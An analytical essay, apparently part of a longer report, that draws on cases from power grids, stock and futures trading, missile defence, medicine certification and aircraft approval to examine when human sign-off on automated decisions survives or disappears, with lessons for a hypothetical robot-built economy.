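In February 2021, a winter storm disabled power plants and gas supplies in Texas, leaving the state short of electricity. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off customers, which removed about 20,000 megawatts of demand at the worst point. Its software treated that demand as if it had disappeared, so the price at times fell to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour, although the market rules allowed $9,000 in a severe shortage. State regulators noticed on the first day and ordered ERCOT to raise the price to the cap. ERCOT kept it there for about 32 hours after the forced blackouts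 ended. The market's independent monitor estimated that this overcharged buyers by $16 billion, but the regulators refused to correct the prices.

People caught the software's mistake within hours and then, in the monitor's view, made an expensive mistake themselves. The lists utilities used to decide who kept power also had gaps. The lists included hospitals, but many gas companies had never registered their equipment as essential, so some utilities cut power to the gas wells and pipelines that supplied the power stations, which made the shortage worse. The lists had looked adequate for years because nobody had needed them on that scale.

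Amazon faced a smaller version of this choice in March 2020, when the pandemic brought more orders than its warehouses could handle. For about three weeks it stopped accepting most new stock other than household staples, medical supplies and goods in high demand. Forecasting how many people will buy a board game isn't enough to decide whether a thermometer should take its space in the warehouse.

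In a robot-built economy, people would always have to choose how much output to consume and how much to put into new factories. They could do this without approving each delivery, for example by voting once a year on the share for consumption and on minimum supplies of food, medicine and power, and letting software allocate the rest. A long debate about next year's share would not delay any factories as long as this year's share stayed in force. But the rule for a deadlock would also be a political choice. If a failed vote meant that all output went into expansion, anyone who wanted faster growth could get it by blocking an agreement.

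## Stock and futures trading: how people left the fast loop and what replaced them

On the American stock market, machines now complete hundreds of trades in the time a person would need to approve one. Unlike grid operators, stock traders had no physical reason to automate. People had carried out trades in New York since 1792, but they lost most of that work within a few years, after the government stopped requiring faster markets to wait for them.

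### How the New York floor worked

Each stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a specialist, a dealer who matched buyers with sellers and traded with their firm's money when one side ran short. Under the traditional system, the specialist executed every trade by hand (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007, *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market*). Other traders on the floor could join in before the trade was complete.

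Computers gradually took over parts of the job. From 1976 brokers could send small orders to the floor electronically, and from 2000 the exchange filled some orders of up to 1,099 shares automatically. Floor traders' share of the exchange's volume fell from more than half at the start of 1999 to a little over 20 percent by June 2006.

The trading floor had some advantages unrelated to speed. According to *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015), floor traders helped each other interpret strange prices and could refuse to deal with colleagues who behaved badly. But some abused their position. In the 1920s, specialists helped manipulate the stocks they were responsible for. Much later, floor traders could still wait for an outsider's order to arrive and then decide whether to trade against it.

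### The rule that made fast markets wait

A trade-through occurs when one market sells shares for $20.01 while another is offering them for $20.00. The old rules for NYSE stocks restricted trade-throughs so that investors would get the best displayed price. They protected prices quoted by people on a trading floor in the same way as prices at which a computer would trade immediately.

That could leave an investor worse off. Suppose the floor offered 1,000 shares at $20.00 and an electronic market offered the same number at $20.01. The buyer's order had to go to the floor first. If it took 15 seconds to find out that the floor's shares were gone, and the electronic price had risen to $20.03 by then, the buyer paid $20 more than if the order had gone straight to the electronic market.

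The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, changed this in 2005 with a set of rules called Regulation NMS. Markets still had to respect better prices elsewhere, but only if a computer would trade at those prices immediately. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) says that a quotation lost this protection if a person could decide what happened to an order after it arrived. At the time, automated markets often responded in one second, compared with 15 seconds for manual ones. Floor trading stayed legal, but other markets no longer had to wait for floor traders to respond.

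The NYSE responded with its Hybrid Market. Between October 2006 and January 2007, it raised the limit for automatic trades from 1,099 shares to 1 million and made automatic execution the default. It gave the new rule as one reason, but it also expected trading volume to grow and thought some customers wanted faster trades. The SEC (2010) compared trading in NYSE-listed stocks before and after the change.

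| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to fill a small order at the NYSE | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| NYSE's share of trading in its own stocks | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Trades per day in those stocks, on all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The first two rows compare January 2005 with October 2009. The others are averages for 2005 and for the first ten months of 2009.

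The NYSE lost much of its business while it was getting faster, so slowness can't be the whole explanation. Beunza and Millo report that its market share dropped sharply after the first attempt at automation and stabilized only after a second attempt in 2008. The old rule had protected the floor, and without it electronic rivals could compete on fees as well as speed. Many paid traders a small rebate for posting offers that others accepted. The NYSE's owner lost less than the floor did, because it also owned NYSE Arca, a fully electronic exchange that by September 2009 handled almost as many shares as the NYSE itself.

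By 2009 people could not have checked each trade, even if everyone had been willing to wait. At ten seconds per check, 22.1 million trades in a six-and-a-half-hour day would have taken more than 9,000 people to check, compared with about 1,200 in 2005. Much of that growth came from automation, because programs split large orders into many small ones. The number of trades rose more than sevenfold while the number of shares traded nearly tripled.

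Trading became faster but not cheaper for investors. Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, found that the Hybrid Market widened spreads. The spread is the gap between the price at which someone can buy immediately and the price at which they can sell. A wider spread compensates people who post offers for the risk of dealing with a trader who knows more, and that risk rose when trading became automatic. Hendershott and Moulton also found that prices became more accurate, with less random noise, but this result is less secure than the one about spreads because their 2007 draft had instead reported more short-lived price swings.

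### How German bond futures left London

A Bund future is a contract to buy or sell German government bonds at a fixed price on a later date. In the 1990s two exchanges offered almost identical versions. At LIFFE in London, traders shouted and signalled to each other in a pit, a method called open outcry. The Deutsche Terminbörse in Frankfurt, later renamed Eurex, had been electronic since it opened in 1990.

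London had most of the trade in Bund futures until late 1997 and had lost nearly all of it by the following summer (Pirrong 2005, *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*; Cantillon and Yin 2007, *How and When Do Markets Tip?*; and a newspaper report, Verity 1998, *Liffe still losing ground to rival*).

| Month | London's share of Bund futures trading |
|---|---|
| January 1997 | about 65% |
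| Summer 1997 | about 70% |
| December 1997 | 50 to 60%, depending on the source |
| March 1998 | about 30% |
| April 1998 | 19% |
| July 1998 | under 5% |
| October 1998 | under 0.1% |

The speed of electronic trading does not explain well why Frankfurt overtook London when it did. Frankfurt had offered electronic trading for seven years by then, and its share stayed at about 30 percent from 1992 to 1996. Breedon and Holland (1998), in *Electronic versus open outcry markets*, found that trading costs in the two markets were similar. When prices were volatile, trading tended to move toward the London floor.

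Cantillon and Yin traced which firms belonged to the Frankfurt and London exchanges during the 1990s and tested four explanations: trading costs, the range of other products, access, and political pressure on German banks. They give most of the credit to access. At first a firm needed an office in Germany to trade in Frankfurt. From January 1996 a European directive let firms trade from anywhere in the European Union, and American regulators soon let firms in the United States connect too. Most of Frankfurt's new members had never belonged to the London exchange, where members still had to keep staff near the pit. These results are preliminary, and they don't show that speed was unimportant, because Cantillon and Yin didn't test it.

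Pirrong emphasises costs. In January 1998 Frankfurt dropped its membership fees and capped what a firm paid for trading, and its share rose by 17 percentage points that month. London didn't cut its fees until late March. Pirrong also cites an estimate that a floor trade cost about three times as much in labour and equipment as an electronic one. Traders prefer a market where many others already trade, because they can buy or sell large amounts there without moving the price. Pirrong concludes that a difference of about 3 percent in total costs was therefore enough to shift the whole market. Frankfurt could exploit that difference only because German banks had agreed in 1991 to keep trading there while the market was still small.

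Human traders were at a disadvantage in access and cost, regardless of how fast they could react. The London exchange needed its traders in one building and had to pay them. A firm in a robot-built economy could face similar problems if its approvals took only minutes but required expensive staff on every site.

The London exchange gave up floor trading even in markets it still led. In May 1998 it dominated trading in more complex interest-rate contracts, and Verity quotes a spokesperson who said no electronic system could replace the pit for these. Members were due to vote on an electronic system that same month. The exchange went fully electronic after losing the trade in Bund futures, closing its last pits in 2000.

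### The race between machines

After people left the fast loop, trading firms kept competing to be fastest. When the SEC was defining an automated quotation in 2005, the shortest time limit anyone proposed was 250 milliseconds. By 2010, some exchanges responded in less than one millisecond. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs place and cancel orders far faster than a person can react, paid to put their computers next to the exchanges' computers.

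Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured this competition in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Suppose the price of a share rises on one market while an old, cheaper offer is still open on another. Several firms rush to accept the old offer while the firm that posted it rushes to cancel it. Ordinary trading records show only who won. The researchers obtained the messages sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts, so they could also see who lost and by how much.

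In the largest British stocks, such races happened about once a minute for each stock. They most often lasted five to ten microseconds (millionths of a second) and accounted for about a fifth of all trading. Six firms had more than 80 percent of the wins and losses. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, 25,000 times as long as a ten-microsecond race.

The average race was worth very little, but together the races cost other investors about half a cent per $100 traded. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide. Most of this competition only decides which firm gets the profit, since the old offer would have disappeared a moment later anyway. Firms can therefore have strong reasons to make decisions faster than people can, even when the extra speed barely benefits anyone else. Exchanges could remove much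 of the reward for speed by processing trades in frequent batches or adding a tiny delay, but few stock exchanges have done so.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by the SEC and the futures regulator, traces the fall to a nervous market and one large sale. An investment company was using a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures. A person had set the program to keep its sales at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

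High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Then a safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. The pause let new buyers respond, and futures prices began to recover, though nobody could have investigated the cause in that time. Other researchers and the exchange have disputed how much the one large sale contributed.

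Individual stocks took longer to recover. Many trading firms' programs had shut themselves off, and staff were deciding whether to restart them. With few real offers left, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Beunza and Millo report that exchanges without a trading floor cancelled more than 15,000 trades, while the NYSE floor didn't have to cancel any.

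The floor avoided such trades partly because the Hybrid Market stopped automatic trading in a stock and returned it to a manual auction when its price moved too far too quickly. Just after the system's launch, trading was automatic 98.9 percent of the time, so people were needed only for the rest and for the opening and closing auctions. Beunza and Millo see the Flash Crash as evidence that keeping floor traders for sudden price moves made the exchange more resilient.

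That comparison covers only the NYSE. When the NYSE switched a stock to manual trading, Regulation NMS no longer protected the exchange's prices for that stock, and other markets could keep trading it. Those rivals complained that the pauses had sent them sellers when they had too few buyers. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) provides better evidence. The pandemic closed the NYSE floor in March 2020 while electronic trading continued. Compared with similar stocks on other exchanges, NYSE stocks became more expensive to trade and their prices less accurate. Floor traders were apparently still useful more than a decade after losing most of the business.

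### Knight Capital and Citigroup

The SEC had proposed compulsory limits on brokers' orders in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, and adopted them that November. Brokers must have automatic controls that reject an order if it is too large, its price looks wrong, or it would put the customer over a set credit limit. Each broker sets its own thresholds, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

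Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock-trading firms, had been subject to this rule for about a year when it nearly went bankrupt in August 2012. A technician installing new software on eight servers had missed one. That server still contained an old program, which the new system accidentally switched on. The old program kept sending orders because it didn't register that earlier ones had been filled. In 45 minutes Knight made about four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

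People at Knight had chances to stop it. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, an internal system sent 97 emails about the fault before trading opened, but nobody had set them up as urgent warnings, and staff didn't act on them. The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the account accumulated billions of dollars' worth. When engineers responded, they made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

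In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell gradually during the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares, causing a brief fall in European share prices, before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup nearly £62 million in 2024.

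Citigroup's trader gave the kind of sign-off that matters for factories, because the order could not have gone ahead without it. The approval was useless because there were too many warnings to read and they were too easy to dismiss. For an order thousands of times too large, a block that nobody on the trading desk could override would have worked better. Knight had set a sensible limit, but it relied on people to notice when the account passed it.

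### Limits, halts and kill switches

After these failures, regulators and exchanges added several automatic controls and strengthened some older ones. The table describes the main controls on American stock trading.

| Control | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order is too large, badly priced or beyond the available credit | The broker's system rejects the order |
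| Price band | Someone tries to trade too far from the average price of the last five minutes | The trade can't go through; if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, that stock pauses for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The main share index falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close | All stocks usually pause for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day after a 20 percent fall |
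| Kill switch | Staff or a monitoring program detect a malfunction | The system cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones |

These controls let people choose a response before they need it. A market-wide halt gives them 15 minutes to find out what is happening, and the exchanges used it four times in March 2020. The short pauses for single stocks and funds work less reliably. On August 24, 2015, they went off almost 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold many shares. Traders couldn't calculate a fund's value while some of the shares it held weren't trading, so the pauses added to the confusion.

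In the European Union, firms that use trading programs must have a kill switch, and their monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average trading rate, about 7,000 unwanted trades would have gone through in five seconds. A person with a kill switch can limit the damage from a fast program, but only an automatic limit can stop the first bad orders.

Some American exchanges plan to start trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on December 6, 2026, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026). This will shorten the nightly break, when exchanges and brokers update their systems, to one hour. That may be too short to prepare for a complicated event such as a merger or a stock split, so the exchanges have agreed to halt any affected stock overnight and reopen it at 8 a.m. while the rest of the market keeps trading. A robot factory that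 ran day and night could similarly pause the few machines that needed a person's attention and keep the rest running.

### What people still decide

A fund manager or investment committee can still decide to buy a million shares of a company. A program then divides this order, which the SEC calls the parent order, into hundreds of child orders and chooses when and where to send each one. The manager or committee has approved the purchase and often a maximum price, but not the individual trades. At high-frequency firms, the program also chooses what to buy, and people decide which strategies it may use and how much money it may risk.

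European rules require someone chosen by senior management to authorise each new trading program, and any substantial change to one, before the firm can use it. The old program keeps running in the meantime.

Regulators also investigate after trades have happened. The official report on the Flash Crash took almost five months, partly because no single record of all orders existed. The SEC later required one, the Consolidated Audit Trail, whose running costs grew to nearly $250 million a year before recent cuts. On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take direct control of it, according to Katten's *Letting the CAT in*. Checking this record doesn't delay trades, but regulators can use it only to punish or correct what has already happened.

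Changing the rules is as slow as ever. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the trade-through rule. Comments were due by August 17, according to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026). Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reports that changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027. In *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), the SEC argues that brokers can now find the best price without the rule. It also blames the rule for helping to increase the number of exchanges, now 17, because brokers must take account of each one's prices. Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC, was one of two commissioners who opposed Regulation NMS in 2005.

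Repeal wouldn't bring back the trading floor's old protection, because brokers could ignore a slow market completely, although they could also choose one if it served their customers better. In September 2026 the SEC moved further from human dealers by allowing some trading in digital versions of shares through automated market makers, programs that set every price by formula. Mondaq's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* describes the permission as temporary and conditional.

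### How far trading resembles a factory

The floor traders were intermediaries more than approvers. An investor had already decided to buy, and the specialist's job was to find a seller. When a faster computer took over that job, the investor lost some useful judgement but still decided what to buy. A planning officer, by contrast, decides whether a factory can be built, and the neighbours it affects aren't customers who can take their business elsewhere. If a machine replaced the officer, they could lose their only chance to object. The trading cases are therefore better evidence about purchasing departments, where people also stand between a buyer and a seller, than about decisions on where to build factories.

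The time scales also differ. A human reaction takes 25,000 times as long as a ten-microsecond trading race. An approval that took 25,000 times as long as building a three-month factory would last more than 6,000 years, while real approvals take between a day and a few years. A trader who is a microsecond late gets nothing, but a day's delay on every investment would barely slow a firm's growth.

Industry has a few races of that kind too. Only one firm can buy a particular ore deposit or the last transformer a supplier can deliver this year, and a firm that can commit within seconds will beat one that has to call a meeting. Firms could handle this as fund managers do, by approving a maximum price beforehand and letting a program bid. These races would be more common if land and materials were scarce, but people could still approve the factories.

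Mistakes are harder to undo in industry. Exchanges could cancel thousands of trades after the Flash Crash and return both sides to where they had started, but a chemical leak can't be reversed that way. The case for checking decisions before they take effect is therefore stronger for factories than it was for trades, and the delay does less harm.

Industry is also harder to stop than trading. A trading program can stop instantly and restart the next morning unchanged, but an aluminium smelter that loses power for more than a few hours can be ruined when the metal solidifies inside it. An industrial kill switch would therefore have to stop the robots that build new plants while leaving some existing plants running. Occasional pauses in construction would slow growth very little. If an economy that doubled every year halted all new investment for a day, it would end up only about 0.2 percent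 smaller than it would have been.

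## Medicines, aircraft, power grids and missile defence: where sign-off ended and where it lasted

In medicines, aircraft, power grids and missile defence, one wrong decision can kill people, and that harm can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade. This is a strong reason to have a person approve such decisions first. Yet machines make some of them alone, and American regulators handed many aircraft approvals to employees of the manufacturer. Four differences might explain where sign-off lasted: how fast events move, how much harm an error does, who suffers that harm, and whether the law binds all competitors alike.

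### Relays that cut faulty power lines

A lightning strike or a fallen branch can short-circuit a power line, raising the current to many times its normal level. If the fault lasts more than a few tenths of a second, it can damage equipment and throw nearby generators out of step with the rest of the grid. To prevent this, a protective relay measures the voltage and current at the end of the line. It divides the voltage by the current to get the impedance, which is roughly proportional to the length of wire between the relay and the fault. If the result indicates a fault on that line, the relay signals a circuit breaker to open. On high-voltage lines this usually takes less than a tenth of a second, faster than a person can react.

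People never had the job of cutting off faulty circuits, since fuses did it in the first city networks of the 1880s. But engineers decide in advance what counts as a fault, and their settings can go out of date. In 1963, engineers in Ontario set a relay to disconnect a line if it carried more than about 375 megawatts. By November 1965, ordinary flows had grown close to that level, and the operators didn't know about the limit. The relay cut off a healthy line, the lines beside it overloaded, and about 30 million people in Canada and the United States lost power.

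Relay settings would go out of date much sooner in a robot-built economy. If the flow on a line doubled every year, a relay set 50 percent above today's flow would disconnect the line after seven months.

In August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected a healthy power line because heavy load and low voltage produced the same reading as a distant fault. Within minutes, the failure spread and cut power to about 50 million people. Operators had had more than an hour to prevent it, but they hadn't noticed that their alarm software had failed. The United States later required owners of major lines to set such relays to tolerate about one and a half times a line's rated load. The owners had little competitive reason to resist, since faster relays don't win them customers.

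### Patriot missiles in 2003

Patriot, an American air defence system, has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator approves each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator stops it. Patriot was one of the first American weapons able to use deadly force with little direct human oversight, according to a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS by a psychologist who first worked with the system in the late 1970s.

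Missile defence allows more time than a power line does. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. A crew has less time than that, because the radar must first detect the missile and calculate where it is heading. In a heavy attack the crew would also have to handle many missiles at once.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British fighter in March, killing both crew, and a US Navy fighter in April, killing its pilot. The system had classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which then bombed the battery's radar (Fox News, *Patriot Missile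 Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*).

People could have prevented the British deaths. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The aircraft's identification equipment wasn't working. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

A person seems to have approved the launch against the Navy jet too. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the pilot as killed "upon approval to fire", though only in a title. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) also reports that a military investigation attributed the loss to operators at two batteries. Human approval adds little protection if the person has only a minute to decide and has learned to trust the screen.

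The Defense Science Board found that the radio system for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Batteries also received too little information from other radars and aircraft. The largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack better than the war the crews were fighting. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas that Patriot was defending. If the system misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000, it would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Patriot batteries actually fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so almost one target in five was friendly.

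The lecture slides suggest why crews still used automatic mode. By their estimate, failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken launch would kill ten, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 1 percent. If the missile would kill only ten people, the chance has to exceed 50 percent. The case for automatic fire therefore depends heavily on what the missile is carrying, and in 2003 commanders feared chemical warheads. Patriot did its main job well, since none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

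By July 2003 an Army briefing had recommended that crews operate Patriot manually and avoid leaving batteries to act on their own, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board later called for more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and new software, displays and training. The US military has also replaced the identification system that failed.

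The Army moved back toward human control even though no treaty required its enemies to accept a similar delay, which is evidence against the idea that competition between rivals always removes human control. But coalition forces controlled the skies over Iraq, and an army under heavy missile attack might have chosen differently. The people who died were also on the Army's own side, which gave it a strong reason to change.

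### One certificate for every batch of medicine

A manufacturer in the European Union can't sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person has certified that the factory made and tested it according to EU manufacturing rules and the medicine's licence. The Qualified Person is a named professional, often a pharmacist or chemist, with the training and experience the law requires. This certification has been required since the 1970s.

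EU law sets no deadline for certification, and much of the wait comes from testing. The standard sterility test for an injection takes 14 days, because microbes need that long to grow to a visible level. Reviewing the records of a routine batch may take hours or a few days, though an unexplained fault can add weeks. These review times are rough, because companies seldom publish them.

The process can be much faster when the product requires it. The radioactive sugar used in many cancer scans loses half its radioactivity every 110 minutes, so a hospital can't wait two weeks for a sterility result. EU rules let the Qualified Person certify such a product conditionally before use, then give final certification once the remaining test results arrive, after the patient has had the injection.

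Producers have mostly tried to shorten the tests and paperwork, and there has been no prominent campaign to replace the Qualified Person. For some products sterilised in their final container, regulators accept records of temperature and pressure instead of a sterility test. Software can also check routine entries and show the reviewer only the unusual ones. During the pandemic, regulators let Qualified Persons work remotely. In July 2025 the European Commission published draft rules on AI in medicine factories, which would keep generative AI out of tasks that directly affect patient safety or product quality.

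The requirement has probably lasted partly because companies can't escape it by moving. A factory in India that sells to Europe needs the same certification as one in Germany. The requirement also costs little per patient, because one batch can contain hundreds of thousands of packs. A late batch of tablets also doesn't delay the construction of future factories.

Certification can catch only the problems that somebody thought to check for. In 2018 regulators recalled many blood pressure medicines containing valsartan after finding a probable carcinogen in them. A Chinese supplier had changed its production process in 2012. Qualified Persons then certified affected batches for years because the standard tests didn't cover that impurity.

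### Two pilots in the cockpit

The autopilot flies an airliner for most of the journey, but Europe and the United States still require at least two pilots on board. The pilots stay ready to take over, and each can catch the other's mistakes. This differs from a sign-off because they don't approve each small correction the autopilot makes.

Better equipment gradually replaced the navigator, radio operator and flight engineer who flew on many long-haul airliners in the 1950s. Manufacturers now propose that one pilot fly the cruise while the other sleeps, according to *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). Some long flights that now carry three pilots so that they can take turns resting might then need only two.

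The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, cites the industry's needs and possible gains in safety and efficiency as reasons for studying single-pilot operations. In June 2025 it concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot would be as safe as two, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). EASA has paused its work on new rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that before EASA reconsiders, cockpits would need automatic backups and systems to manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats.

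Pilots' unions had campaigned against the change. IFALPA, their international federation, warns of fatigue, pilots falling ill while alone, and errors that no colleague would notice. Its members' jobs are at stake, but EASA's study supports its main point. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) predicts that Airbus will continue its research.

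The standard of proof also favours the existing rule, because only those who want to remove a pilot have to show that the change is safe. Suppose flights with two pilots have one fatal accident in ten million. Showing from experience, with 95 percent confidence, that single-pilot cruise was no worse would take about 30 million flights without a fatal accident. Regulators can't allow that many flights just to find out, so they have to rely on simulators and on judgement about rare events.

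### How Boeing's staff came to approve Boeing's designs

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new aircraft design with a type certificate and each finished aircraft with an airworthiness certificate. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes how Congress encouraged the agency to delegate much of this work to manufacturers' employees. The FAA had already been delegating work to them for decades, because they knew the products and its own staff was limited.

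In 2005 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a programme under which a company runs its own unit of people authorised to act for the agency. The FAA argued in *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) that this would be more efficient and let it concentrate on the most safety-critical matters. When it later planned to delegate more, its staff unions asked why. Their 2017 report, *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”*, lists the reasons managers gave, including a lack of resources and the industry's concern that the FAA was on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when a project finishes. The industry was objecting to the delay that sign-off caused, as a robot builder might.

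Boeing was in a hurry by then. In December 2010 its European rival Airbus had launched the A320neo, which Airbus said would use up to 15 percent less fuel. In January 2011 Boeing's head of commercial aircraft told staff that the company probably wouldn't put new engines on the 737. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines warned Boeing that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines, later called the MAX. An analyst estimated that it would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

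The new engines were larger and affected the plane's stability, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing didn't tell most pilots about it. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The most detailed investigation is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The committee concluded that this delegation was excessive and had weakened the FAA's oversight.

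Some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about problems and didn't report them to the agency. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the authorised employees knew of this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 one authorised employee agreed to Boeing's plan not to present MCAS as a new function. Presenting it as new might have required more certification work and pilot training. Another raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but only inside Boeing. In a company survey that year, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded reported "undue pressure".

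The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but the Transportation Department's inspector general reached compatible conclusions. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The plane had every approval it needed, but the people responsible for the final decision lacked the information to make it well.

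Less delegation might not have prevented the crashes. The committee also describes cases, including one on the MAX, in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. Competition with Airbus explains the rush and the reluctance to add pilot training better than it explains delegation, which began decades earlier. Boeing saved perhaps $7 billion in development costs by fitting new engines to an existing design instead of developing a new aircraft, but by January 2020 it estimated that the crashes would cost it almost $19 billion.

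### Stricter certification, and the pressure to speed it up again

On October 5, 2018, less than four weeks before the first crash, a law directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. Congress repealed those provisions in December 2020 and made it illegal for a company to put undue pressure on employees who act for the FAA. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency now delegates less and reviews each new member of the manufacturers' units that do delegated work. Independent experts also examine some projects for dangers that the main team may have missed.

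The stricter process took years. The FAA approved the MAX 7, a smaller version of the plane, in August 2026 after more than eight years of review. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant safety-critical work, including work on flight controls and assumptions about how pilots react. The larger MAX 10 followed on October 20. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) calls it the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 law. The FAA required a better version of the kind of sensor that failed in both crashes, and Boeing will also fit it to existing planes.

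Boeing could keep selling versions that already had approval, so the wait didn't stop production. Daily Sabah's *Boeing 737 Max 10 gets FAA approval, clearing way for deliveries* reports that the wait helped Airbus win a larger share of the market. Some of the delay came from technical faults, such as an engine part that could overheat, rather than from the review itself.

The FAA has also returned an approval power it had taken from Boeing. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for finished MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some of these planes in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months in which quality findings were similar in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, Boeing regained the right to certify all of these planes on July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026).

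Alternating weeks make a fairly good test, because the same factories were building the same planes. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them, and eight months is too short to reveal a rare defect. The FAA argues that its inspectors can do more good earlier in production, and one accident supports this. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in mid-air. The FAA was then certifying every finished MAX itself, and its final check hadn't caught the fault.

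In 2026, Boeing regained the power to confirm that a finished plane matches an approved design. That is closer to a Qualified Person's job than to judging whether a new system such as MCAS is safe. But pressure on design approval is also rising. At Boeing's plant in October, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the company needed faster certification to keep beating its European and Chinese competitors. The FAA had proposed changes to certification in June and took comments until September 24, but it has set no date for a final rule, according to *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026).

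### The four fields compared

Aircraft take up two rows in the table because the two-pilot rule and certification turned out differently.

| Field | How fast events move | What an error can cost | Who bears most of the cost | Does law bind all competitors alike? | What happened to human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids: faulty lines | Under a tenth of a second | Ruined equipment or a blackout | Customers and grid companies | Yes, but they don't compete on this | People set limits and never approved each cut |
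| Missile defence: Patriot | Seconds to minutes | A missile gets through, or a friendly crew dies | Troops, aircrew and civilians | No | Largely automatic in 2003, then a push for more operator control |
| Medicines: EU batches | Hours to weeks | Harm to many patients | Patients | Yes, for everyone selling in the EU | A person still certifies each batch |
| Aircraft: two pilots | Seconds to hours | Hundreds of deaths | Passengers and crew | Mostly, through similar national rules | Lasted |
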